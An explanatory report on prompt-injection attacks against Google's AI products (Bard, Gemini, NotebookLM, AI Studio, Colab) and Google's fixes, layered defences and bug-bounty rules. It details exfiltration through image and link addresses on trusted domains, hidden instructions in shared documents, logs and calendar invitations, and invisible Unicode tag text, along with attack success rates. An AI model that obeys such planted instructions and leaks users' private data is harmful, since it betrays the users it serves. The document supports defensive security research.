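# How Google has handled reports of prompt-injection data leaks in Bard, Gemini and Antigravity

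## How can hidden text make an assistant leak data, and what did Google fix in Bard?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It became a pressing security problem for Google in September 2023, when the company connected Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to people's email and files. Since then, outside researchers have repeatedly shown that a shared document, a calendar invitation or a web page can make one of Google's AI products send private data to a stranger. Google fixed some of these leaks within weeks and declined to fix others. It put a few on a public list of known issues, which are flaws it says it already knows about and will not pay anyone to report again. It is still unclear whether leaks of this kind are ordinary bugs or the result of a limit of language models that no single patch will remove.

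### Text that a model should read but not obey

An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any email or document the user wants help with into one long prompt. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the whole prompt, and nothing in that process separates instructions to follow from material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types a database command into a field such as a website's search box and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent that attack by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the visitor's text. Language models have no such separation, and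 David C thought in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fixed as completely.

Developers label the parts of a prompt to show which text came from the user and which came from a web page or file. But these labels help less than one would hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

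Early discussion of prompt injection mostly assumed direct injection, in which the user tries to make a chatbot break its rules or reveal its operator's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where an assistant is likely to read it for someone else. In David C's example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. The recruiter has done nothing careless. Email makes the attack even easier, since anyone can send one.

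A chatbot that follows an attacker's hidden instruction still only produces text on the user's own screen. For data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to someone outside, the attacker also needs an exfiltration channel, which is a product feature that carries the data out. In *Trust No AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) describes several. Images can load automatically, and messaging programs may fetch a preview of any link that appears in a chat. A user may click a link that has private text added to its address. The model may also have tools, such as a web browser, that contact outside servers directly. Ordinary code can close these channels, but nobody has managed to stop the injection itself that way.

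The image channel matters most for the early Google cases. Chatbots commonly format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, which the web page converts to HTML for display. HTML gives only a picture's address, and the browser has to fetch the picture from there. Suppose the address is `https://pictures.example/cat.png?note=lunch+at+noon`. The browser asks the server at pictures.example for cat.png and sends the part after the question mark with the request. Whoever runs the server can read "lunch at noon" in its log, even if the server never returns a picture. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* points out that this is also one reason Gmail sometimes holds back the images in a message until the reader clicks, because a sender can give each email its own image address and see who opened it. In a Markdown image leak, the model writes the address and can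 fill in the note with anything from the conversation.

### The Bard leak of September 2023

Google launched Bard Extensions on 19 September 2023. In *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, Pinsky (2023), a product director for Bard, told users that Bard could find information for them in Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search. Pinsky promised that human reviewers would not see users' Gmail, Docs and Drive content and that Google would not use it to show them ads or train the model. The announcement does not mention the risk that an email or document might contain text meant to steer Bard.

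Rehberger reported a working leak to Google that same day. He had discussed the idea with Joseph Thacker and with Kai Greshake of the indirect-injection paper, and he described the attack in *Hacking Google Bard* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The user first chats with Bard about something private, then asks it about a Google Doc that the attacker has shared. The extension fetches the file, and its text, including the attacker's instructions, joins the conversation in the prompt. Bard follows the instructions and answers with a Markdown image whose address contains the opening words of the chat. Bard's web page turns this into an HTML image, and the browser immediately requests it without a click from the user, which sends those words to the attacker.

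Rehberger's first attempt failed at the last step because Bard's page had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule set by a website that limits which domains the browser may load content from. Bard's policy allowed images from google.com, googleusercontent.com and several other Google domains, but not from an outsider's server, so the browser never sent the request. A CSP is a deterministic control, because ordinary code in the browser enforces it and the wording of a document cannot override it.

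But Google lets its customers run their own code on some of its domains. Google Apps Script, a service for automating documents and spreadsheets, gives each user-written script an address on script.google.com. Rehberger wrote a script that copied any data in the request's address into his own Google Doc, then had Bard point the image to that script. The domain was on the list, so the browser sent the data. The policy worked as written, but it was apparently based on the assumption that only Google receives data sent to a Google address, which is false for domains that host customers' code.

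A second team found the same weakness that month, during a bug-bounty event that Google held for its AI products. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) describes how he and Justin Gardner got the text of an email out of Gmail through an image address. They noticed that Google Cloud customers' own servers can get addresses under googleusercontent.com, which was also on Bard's list. Google paid them $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus. In their published demonstration, they typed the instruction directly into Bard, so it tested only the channel, whereas Rehberger's also tested delivering the instruction through a document. Carta writes that the two groups had not discussed the flaw, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find.

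On 19 October, thirty days after reporting the leak, Rehberger asked Google for an update because he wanted to show the attack at a security conference. Google replied that it had fixed the problem and that he could go ahead. The fix may already have been in place for some time. When he looked, the CSP had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he concluded that Google had probably added a filter to keep data out of image addresses. Embrace The Red presents this as an outsider's inference.

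Some later evidence is consistent with a filter on addresses. *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* reports tests of Gemini that Capitella disclosed to Google in May 2024. Every attempt to make Gemini produce an image address with data inside ended the chat with an error, and links with data in them failed too. But the tests came seven months after the Bard fix, and Google could have added the protection at any point in between.

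In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison asked in November 2023 how Google's mitigation worked and how well it would stand up to variations of the attack. The question was fair, because a filter has to tell a harmless address from one that contains somebody's secrets, and text can be disguised in many ways. Carta's team had already got past such a filter in September, when Bard refused requests that mentioned the customer-server domain. Microsoft handled the same leak differently after Rehberger found it in its chatbot. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, by June 2023 Microsoft had introduced a CSP that allowed images from just four Bing hosts, which avoided the need to judge what an address contained. It is unknown why Google did not shorten Bard's list. One guess is that a tighter policy might have stopped Bard from showing pictures from Google Search. Google has since gone further for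 Gemini, where it says a sanitiser refuses to display any images from external addresses.

### The same leak in four other products

Before it gave Bard access to people's inboxes, Google had already accepted a report of a leak through the same channel in another product. On 30 August 2023, twenty days before Extensions launched, Rehberger reported a Markdown image leak in Generative AI Studio, a tool for developers within Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform. Google accepted the report in 22 minutes and paid a reward on 16 September. It confirmed a fix on 19 October, the same day as Bard's, though Rehberger suspects in Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* that the fix was some weeks old by then. As far as he could tell, the studio had stopped turning links and images into HTML, which he thought was probably the best fix available, at least for a product that can do without images. The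 danger was smaller than in Bard because the studio could not yet fetch outside documents, so a victim would normally have had to paste the hostile text in by hand. Google rated the problem as high impact but low likelihood.

The next case, on 29 November 2023, involved Colab, Google's online notebook for writing and running code. The developers had instructed its new chatbot not to display images, which suggests that someone on the team had seen the risk. Rehberger got round this easily, because such an instruction is only more text in the prompt, competing with whatever the attacker has written. Again, a victim had to paste something in, but Rehberger expected Google to start feeding whole notebooks to the model and reported the flaw before that could happen. Google fixed it, closed the ticket in January and paid him nothing.

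His prediction came true in 2024. By then the image channel was shut, but Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) shows that links could still leak data. Colab sent people who clicked a link to a confirmation page first, unless the link led to a Google domain, as Apps Script addresses do. In Rehberger's demonstration, one click sent off the user's name and email address along with the notebook's source code. Like Bard's CSP, the confirmation page failed because it trusted Google domains, although this time the attacker needed the user to click.

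Google was slowest with NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that users upload. Rehberger's test file was a customer list in which one customer, Sarah, had put instructions in her description field. When the user looked Sarah up, NotebookLM leaked another customer's details through an image request. A variant leaked sales figures from a separate document. An attacker therefore needed control of only one field in someone else's database and did not have to share a file with the victim. Rehberger reported this on 4 December 2023 and Google confirmed it, but 132 days later Google had still not fixed it, and he published Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. The NotebookLM team then contacted him directly. Willison dates the fix to 18 April 2024, a few days after the post.

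Publicity also seems to have helped with AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out Gemini models. Rehberger had already written up one image leak there in 2024, under a title that included the words "Possible Regression and Fix". In August he found another. In his demonstration, which used a folder of employee performance reviews, instructions in one employee's file made AI Studio send out summaries of everyone else's reviews, with one image request per file. He could not tell whether an old fix had lapsed or the flaw had always been there, because AI Studio had no CSP. Google's security intake gave him no date for a fix. He tagged Logan Kilpatrick of Google on X, and within 24 hours AI Studio was showing image tags as plain text, according to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*.

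### Why closing it once was not enough

Part of the explanation is organisational. An image leak happens in the code that displays the model's answer, and each of these products had its own web page with its own rules, so a filter in Bard did not protect NotebookLM. Rehberger complained in the Colab post that Google had triaged, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently. His dates support this, with one report accepted in 22 minutes and another still unfixed after four months. In 2026 he wrote about the same problem at OpenAI, whose Mac and iPhone apps had for a time lacked a protection that ChatGPT's website already had. He observed in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that a company can have a good mitigation and some of its developers will still not know about it. The pattern at Google looks much the same, though Google has not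 said whether that happened there.

One shared display component with a strict image rule would have prevented many of these leaks, but not all. The AI Studio fix took a day once someone picked it up, so these holes cannot have been very hard to close. But each fix closed one channel for leaking data and left the model as easy to steer as before. Willison called such attacks inevitable wherever a system combines private data with untrusted input. If he is right, any new feature that can contact an outside server is a possible new channel. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak through Gemini's browsing tool that the restrictions on images and links did not cover.

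Leaks through image addresses also appeared in newer Google products. In June 2025 the security firm Noma reported that a planted email, calendar invitation or shared document could make Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, put results from a search of a firm's mail and files into an image address. An employee only had to run a routine search. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Google resolved the problem by November but did not disclose how. Antigravity, Google's AI programming editor, also had an image leak.

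Rehberger found the same leak in products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Discord. The mistake in Bard's CSP has also appeared outside Google. In January 2026 Willison described a leak in the email assistant Superhuman AI, whose CSP allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain, and a form will store any data sent in its URL.

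## How do Google's layered defences work, and how well do they hold?

The fixes in Bard, NotebookLM and AI Studio each closed one exfiltration channel in one product. In June 2025, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described a broader approach for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, Google's suite of office tools such as Gmail and Docs. In a layered defence, an attack must get past several imperfect protections to succeed. Google says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect, which is a more modest goal than stopping attacks.

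### One email, layer by layer

Suppose a stranger sends an office worker what looks like a routine question about an invoice. The email also contains hidden instructions for Gemini to find a password-reset message in the worker's inbox and pass on its contents. The worker then asks Gemini to summarise the unread mail.

Gmail's ordinary filters check the email first. Google says they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but this email carries no malware and advertises nothing, so it may get through. When Gemini fetches the mail, content classifiers examine it. These are separate machine-learning models that Google built from a catalogue of attacks, including ones that outside researchers had reported. If they flag the invoice email, Gemini drops it and summarises the rest, and if they flag everything, Gemini gives no summary. The classifiers can remove hostile text before it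 does any harm, but they have to judge wording, so an attacker who finds an unfamiliar phrasing may get past them.

If the classifiers miss the email, the next two protections rely on Gemini's judgement. Google puts extra instructions around the content, telling the model to do the user's task and ignore any orders it finds there. This takes little effort and needs no knowledge of the particular attack, but the instructions are still only text in the prompt, much like the instruction against images that failed in Colab. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection, a method called adversarial training, which should help it notice such orders more often and carry on with the summary.

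If Gemini follows the hidden text anyway, the attacker still has to get the data out. Gemini's sanitiser, a deterministic control, blocks all external images, so a link is more likely to work. Gemini identifies suspicious links with the help of Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, and replaces them with "suspicious link removed". Checking an address against known threats does not depend on Gemini's judgement either, but it may miss a domain that the attacker registered that morning.

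The hidden text might instead tell Gemini to take an action, for example to delete the worker's meetings. Before some risky operations, Gemini shows the user the planned action and waits for confirmation. Ordinary code can enforce this pause, but it can't make the user read the message carefully. Confirmation also doesn't prevent a bad link from appearing in a summary, because the worker asked for the summary.

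Finally, if one of the defences catches the email, the worker sees a security notice with a link to a help page. The notice may make the worker warier of the sender's next message, but it doesn't block attacks itself, and the worker gets no warning about an email that the other layers miss.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Google DeepMind had tested the model's own resistance to these attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that gave Gemini invented conversations, each containing a secret such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of the latest email, which contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called its email-sending function with the attacker's address and the correct secret. In another version, the text was in a shared calendar event, and the attack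 succeeded only if Gemini copied the secret into the event's description. The attacker did not know the secret or the conversation, so a single text had to work across many conversations. The attack success rate is the share of unseen test conversations in which the text worked.

Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to write these texts:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose a text and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply.
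- Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise that probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) sees only Gemini's replies and favours texts whose replies come closest to the function call the attacker wants.

In every setting, at least one attack method succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. A highly effective attack text cost less than $10 to produce.

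The team then generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the injected request and did the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. They left the calendar function out of the training data to see whether the resistance would carry over to a new tool. The table gives each attack method's highest success rate at stealing a passport number from the two models, with no other defences in place.

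| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but much of that comes from Beam Search. The average is only about 29 points for the two methods that write ordinary sentences. Gemini 2.5 had become very good at ignoring strings of random tokens, but was much less good with well-phrased requests. Shi and colleagues think its greater general ability probably contributed to this weakness. They had occasionally found that models that follow instructions better are also easier to attack.

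The team wrote that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested it only with older attacks. Before running the new attacks, they tried the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. These figures are not directly comparable with the table because the prompts covered other tools and other kinds of secret. The team had seen something similar when they tried eight extra defences on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack method, attacks tuned to the defence did at least as well as attacks that were not. With a filter for odd-looking text, the best attack still succeeded over 90% of the time, even at a setting that would wrongly flag 1% of harmless content.

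One of the most effective extra defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. It resembles the reminders in Google's products. In the calendar test, the TAP attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Combining layers therefore helped, though most of the improvement in this test came from the warning. The warning could also interfere with legitimate requests, such as when a user wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test, in which the attacker wants just one function call, than it would against a longer attack.

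These figures measure Gemini without its other layers of defence, so they don't give the chance that a real malicious email would succeed. They also describe models from 2025. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that further training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rates.

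Willison argues that in security, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because the attacker will look for the 1% that work and needs only one success. This seems too harsh on a filter that is one layer among several, since it still makes attacks harder. His argument is still a good reason not to rely on the filter alone to protect private data, especially when an attacker can send the same email to a million people.

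Real attackers do not seem to have tried very hard yet, at least on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for known patterns of prompt injection, then had Gemini and human reviewers check the matches. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI tools away. The few that aimed to steal data were crude. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The archive contains no private email, so the search is weak evidence about what reaches people's inboxes.

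### Ways around the filters

Outside researchers have tested the layers in Google's products. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws that Google has since fixed. Tenable found that Gemini restricted images and links, cut suspicious answers short and sometimes refused to answer, so it looked for a way to extract data without using the answer. It found one in the tool Gemini uses to read web pages. At first Gemini refused to put private data in a web address. The researchers then imitated the form of its internal browsing command, which they had seen in the panel that displays the model's reasoning. Gemini requested a page from their server using an address that contained the user's saved information, without having to display anything suspicious on the screen.

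The other two flaws concerned how hostile text reaches Gemini. The first was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers understand the logs of services they run on Google Cloud. Anyone who contacts a public service leaves text in its log, including a field that normally identifies their browser. Tenable put instructions in that field, and when an engineer asked Gemini to explain the entry, the explanation included a phishing link. The attacker did not need an account or any contact with the engineer. In the second, a malicious website added searches to a visitor's search history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. Gemini treated those searches as instructions and produced a link containing the visitor's saved information.

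Google used different kinds of repair. It stopped showing clickable links in log summaries, which closes that channel whatever the log contains. It also blocked leaks through browsing during indirect prompt injection, though Tenable does not explain how. For the search-history flaw, it withdrew the vulnerable model and continued hardening the feature. Improving a model or classifier is a less certain repair than closing a channel. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 that notifications from messaging apps could carry injected instructions to Gemini, and Google confirmed in November 2025 that better classifiers had mitigated the attack.

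Links are the clearest gap. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* confirms that Gemini blocks the image leak but shows that a link to a new domain can still carry private data if the user clicks it. This seems to conflict with Tenable's observation, published days before Checkmarx reported the problem, that Gemini sent links through a google.com address and no longer handled them as it once had. Both could be right if, for example, the google.com address forwarded the click with the data included. Tenable's own search-history attack also ended with a link that leaked data when clicked.

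Checkmarx reported the leak on 5 October 2025. Four days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but gave the researchers a different reason, that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Removing links is technically possible, as Google had just shown with its log summaries, so the difficulty is presumably that a general assistant is much less useful without them. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises users to avoid clicking links from untrustworthy sources. This advice is harder to follow when the link appears in Gemini's own summary and comes from an untrustworthy email the user has not read.

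### Can anyone patch prompt injection?

Google's staff do not promise a permanent fix. Gavish writes that one cannot "solve" indirect prompt injection and move on. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls the model that plans the browser agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted web pages. Shi and colleagues cite an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove the weakness.

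David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. David C thinks it is possible to reduce the risk and limit the damage, but not to cure the problem in a language model. In its guidance on building agents, Google told developers to keep trusted instructions unambiguously separate from untrusted data in the prompt. Willison replied that this was impossible.

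The reply is that developers do not have to make the model reliable if they can restrict what it can do. Google recommends combining deterministic controls with defences based on the model's reasoning. David C would put most of the effort into the deterministic controls, and passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Gemini could not search the worker's inbox after reading the invoice email, because the stranger who sent it cannot. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

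Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, built a system called CaMeL around this kind of restriction (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL treats the model as an untrusted component. A model first turns the user's request into a short program, without seeing the emails or web pages the program will handle. Ordinary code then runs the program. That code labels data by its source and checks each tool call against a policy (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). For the worker's request, the program would fetch the unread mail and have it summarised, and the hidden text could not add a step that searches for password resets. If the worker had also asked Gemini to send a reply, the policy could keep data from other emails out of it.

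Unlike a classifier, this protection does not depend on recognising an attack, but it makes the system somewhat less useful. A request like "do whatever Anna's email asks" is hard to turn into a fixed program, because the steps are in the untrusted email. Someone also has to write policies that block leaks without blocking ordinary work. The hidden text could still make the summary false, because CaMeL controls what the system does with data but cannot check whether a sentence is true.

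Google has used part of the idea in Chrome, whose AI agent can click and type on websites. Parker describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but no web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. It is still a model making a judgement, so a harmful action that looks right for the task might get through. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for each task, and makes some of them read-only. For example, an agent buying ingredients for a recipe has no need to open the user's webmail, even if a comment under the recipe contains instructions to do so. The first release had a simpler version of these limits that did not yet keep a separate list of read-only sites.

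Another check in Chrome deals with the kind of leak Tenable found. When the model writes a web address for the agent to open, ordinary code allows it only if the address is already known and public. An address with someone's private data added to it should fail. An attacker can get a link past Safe Browsing by registering a new domain, but that does not work against this check. However, Parker describes the check as a control on where the agent goes, and a person can still click a link in a chat answer. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google was also offering companies rules that stop an agent from moving sensitive data just as they would stop an employee.

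Workspace still has its 2025 layers of defence, but Google can now adjust some of them faster. Gavish describes a central policy engine that controls which tools Gemini may call, which combinations of tools it may use and how web addresses are handled. Staff can change the engine's settings faster than they can retrain a model, and can also use it to block the text pattern of a new attack. Such blocklists are useful in an emergency, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways.

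The newest restrictions are in Workspace Studio, where people set up automated tasks called "flows". *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes a classifier that monitors a flow from prompt to output and halts it if outside content seems to have changed its course. Each flow also has its own limited permissions, so one that sends Gmail messages cannot open the owner's Drive files. Administrators can also bar Gemini from Drive files with a certain label. But if an injected email takes over the Gmail flow, the flow can still access the owner's whole mailbox. Administrators can require the owner's approval before a flow sends anything outside the company, but that protection depends on the owner noticing what is in the message.

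## Which prompt-injection reports does Google accept as security bugs?

Researchers who find a leak in a Google product usually report it through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), a bug bounty that pays outsiders for qualifying reports. The program's rules show which prompt injections Google regards as security problems and which it prefers to handle differently.

### What qualified in 2023

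In October 2023, a month after the Bard leaks, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. Two kinds of prompt injection qualified. One was invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or other assets. The other targeted a tool whose answers are used in decisions that directly affect users. Software that screens job applicants, as in David C's example, seems to fit. Researchers could also report a way to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model, but only if those instructions contained sensitive information.

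Google excluded jailbreaks, in which a user gets a chatbot to produce content it should refuse, if they happened in the user's own session. It also excluded false answers. Google already had a separate reporting channel for such problems, and in a jailbreak only the person who asked for the bad output sees it. Google also paid nothing for issues it already knew about. This is a normal rule that keeps a company from paying for the same flaw many times, but it became contentious when Google applied it to unfixed leaks in Antigravity.

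The list of prompt attacks had no entry for the leak that Rehberger and Carta's team had just found in Bard, in which an image request copies an email to a stranger without changing the victim's account. Such a report could still qualify under a general entry for other flaws that met the bounty's usual standards, and Google did pay Carta's team, but a researcher would have had to guess that the entry applied. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two security engineering managers at Google, later admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

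### Vulnerabilities and abuse risks

The AI criteria were part of Google's Abuse VRP, which pays for reports of ways to misuse a product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define a security vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature that lacks sufficient safeguards. One of Google's examples is a social app that lets people check which of their contacts have joined. Most users want to find their friends, but a spammer could build a database by looking up huge numbers of contacts. The remedy is to limit lookups and keep the feature.

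Prompt injection can count as either a security bug or an abuse risk. Bard's page allowed images from addresses where anyone could run code, a loophole that Google could close. Gemini's ability to read a stranger's calendar invitation is a feature, and an assistant that ignored every outside message would not be much use. Google's description of abuse risks closely resembles David C's view that the danger of prompt injection can be reduced but not eliminated. So if Google classes a report as an abuse risk, the researcher should probably expect a new safeguard at most.

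Google set rewards for abuse reports by impact and probability. A report that scored high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one that scored low on both earned only a public credit. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice the attack. All else being equal, a hidden instruction should therefore have scored higher than a visible one.

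### The AI bounty of October 2025

On 6 October 2025 Google moved these reports into a separate AI VRP. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, wrote that the company had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports and wanted one clear set of rules. The programme covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is an integral part of the problem. It has eight categories:

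| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear effect on security |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML that other people see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that a user wrote it |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters |
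| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment with little action by the victim |
| Access control bypass | Gets data out of resources that should be off limits |
| Unauthorised use | Turns on server features without permission |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops a service from working |

Google pays most for flaws in what it calls flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. For these products, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists top rewards of $20,000 for rogue actions and $15,000 for sensitive data exfiltration. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise a payment to $30,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for phishing enablement and model theft. Leaks of private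 data now have their own category, which they lacked in 2023.

News reports disagreed about whether Google's AI bug bounty covered prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that it did not, while TechRadar listed prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered. The confusion is understandable because Google excluded direct prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend), but included some injection attacks in its examples of qualifying bugs. One example, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Another is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

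The rules therefore depend on what the injection does and whom it affects. Google may pay $15,000 for a report of an email that makes Gemini send the recipient's inbox to a stranger. Someone whose own prompt tricks Gemini into writing something rude should use the feedback button instead.

Google's reasons for the exclusion are practical. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that feedback sent from within a product records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these to diagnose the behaviour and train the whole model against it. A bounty for jailbreaks would also be hard to run, since people can rephrase a successful one endlessly and ask for payment each time. People can also rephrase an indirect injection endlessly, but Google avoids the problem by paying for a harmful result, such as stolen email, so it can treat ten phrasings that produce the same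 result as one bug.

The phrase "without the victim's approval" is somewhat open to interpretation. Checkmarx reported its link leak, which needed a click, the day before the new programme began. Someone who clicks a link in a summary has agreed to open a web page, but has hardly agreed to send it their private data. Google had fixed Tenable's search-history attack, which also ended with a click, so the need for a click does not by itself decide whether a report qualifies.

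The bounty changes that Google announced in 2026 seem to have mainly affected programmes other than the AI VRP. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes an overhaul of the Android and Chrome programmes in May. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October Google also stopped taking product reports in its open-source bounty after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions. AI-related rewards are still a small part of Google's bounty payments. They came to $890,000 in 2025, about 5% of the total, according to TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026).

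### Invisible text in a calendar invitation

A report that Google received on 18 September 2025, shortly before the AI VRP began, illustrates these distinctions. Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, which sells monitoring for companies' use of AI, had tested six assistants for ASCII smuggling, the hiding of instructions in characters that people cannot see but a model can read.

The characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character computers use. An older standard, ASCII, numbers the English letters, digits and common punctuation marks. Unicode includes a block of tag characters that mirrors ASCII, so to find the tag version of a letter one adds hexadecimal E0000 to its ASCII code. The word "Hi" works like this:

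| Letter | ASCII code (hexadecimal) | Tag character |
|---|---|---|
| H | 48 | U+E0048 |
| i | 69 | U+E0069 |

Officially, a tag character should be displayed as nothing, as the linguist Mark Liberman noted in a discussion on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). If someone puts the tag versions of "H" and "i" after the title "Lunch", a calendar still shows "Lunch". But a language model receives the character codes. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* explains that models often interpret tags as the ordinary letters they mirror, so the model may read "LunchHi".

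Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed the hidden text in FireTail's tests, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude did not. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that the last three appear to remove the hidden characters. That is an inference from their answers, and they could also have received the text and ignored it. Either way, their results show that a commercial assistant could avoid the weakness.

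In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, Markopoulos demonstrated the attack on Gemini with a calendar invitation. In a mild version, the calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini told the invited user that the meeting was optional. A longer hidden text replaced the description, meeting link and organiser, so Gemini named a former US president as the sender. The attack worked when Gemini read the event for the user, even if the user had not accepted the invitation.

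This is spoofing, in which an attacker passes off false information as coming from someone else. An employee who asks Gemini about the next meeting might hear that the finance director organized it and then open the attacker's link. But no private data left the victim's account in the demonstration.

Some coverage suggested otherwise. The headline of Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) added that the flaw "could send your sensitive info to a stranger". FireTail had raised this possibility for assistants connected to an inbox, where a hidden instruction might tell the model to search for private messages and pass them on. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* also covers this scenario, but FireTail does not seem to have published a test in which such an attack worked on Gemini.

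The scenario is still plausible. Hidden text can carry any instruction that visible text can, and Tenable had found a working exfiltration channel in Gemini's browsing tool. Nassi, Cohen and Yair had also shown that injections in event titles, email subjects and names of shared files could make Gemini-powered assistants switch on home appliances, start a video call that filmed the user or reveal the user's location. Someone who hid such an injection in invisible characters could do much more harm than displaying a false organiser. But to steal data, they would also need a channel that Google had left open, and FireTail's report did not identify one.

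### Was Google right to refuse?

Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and took no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google also argued that a change would not make its users less exposed.

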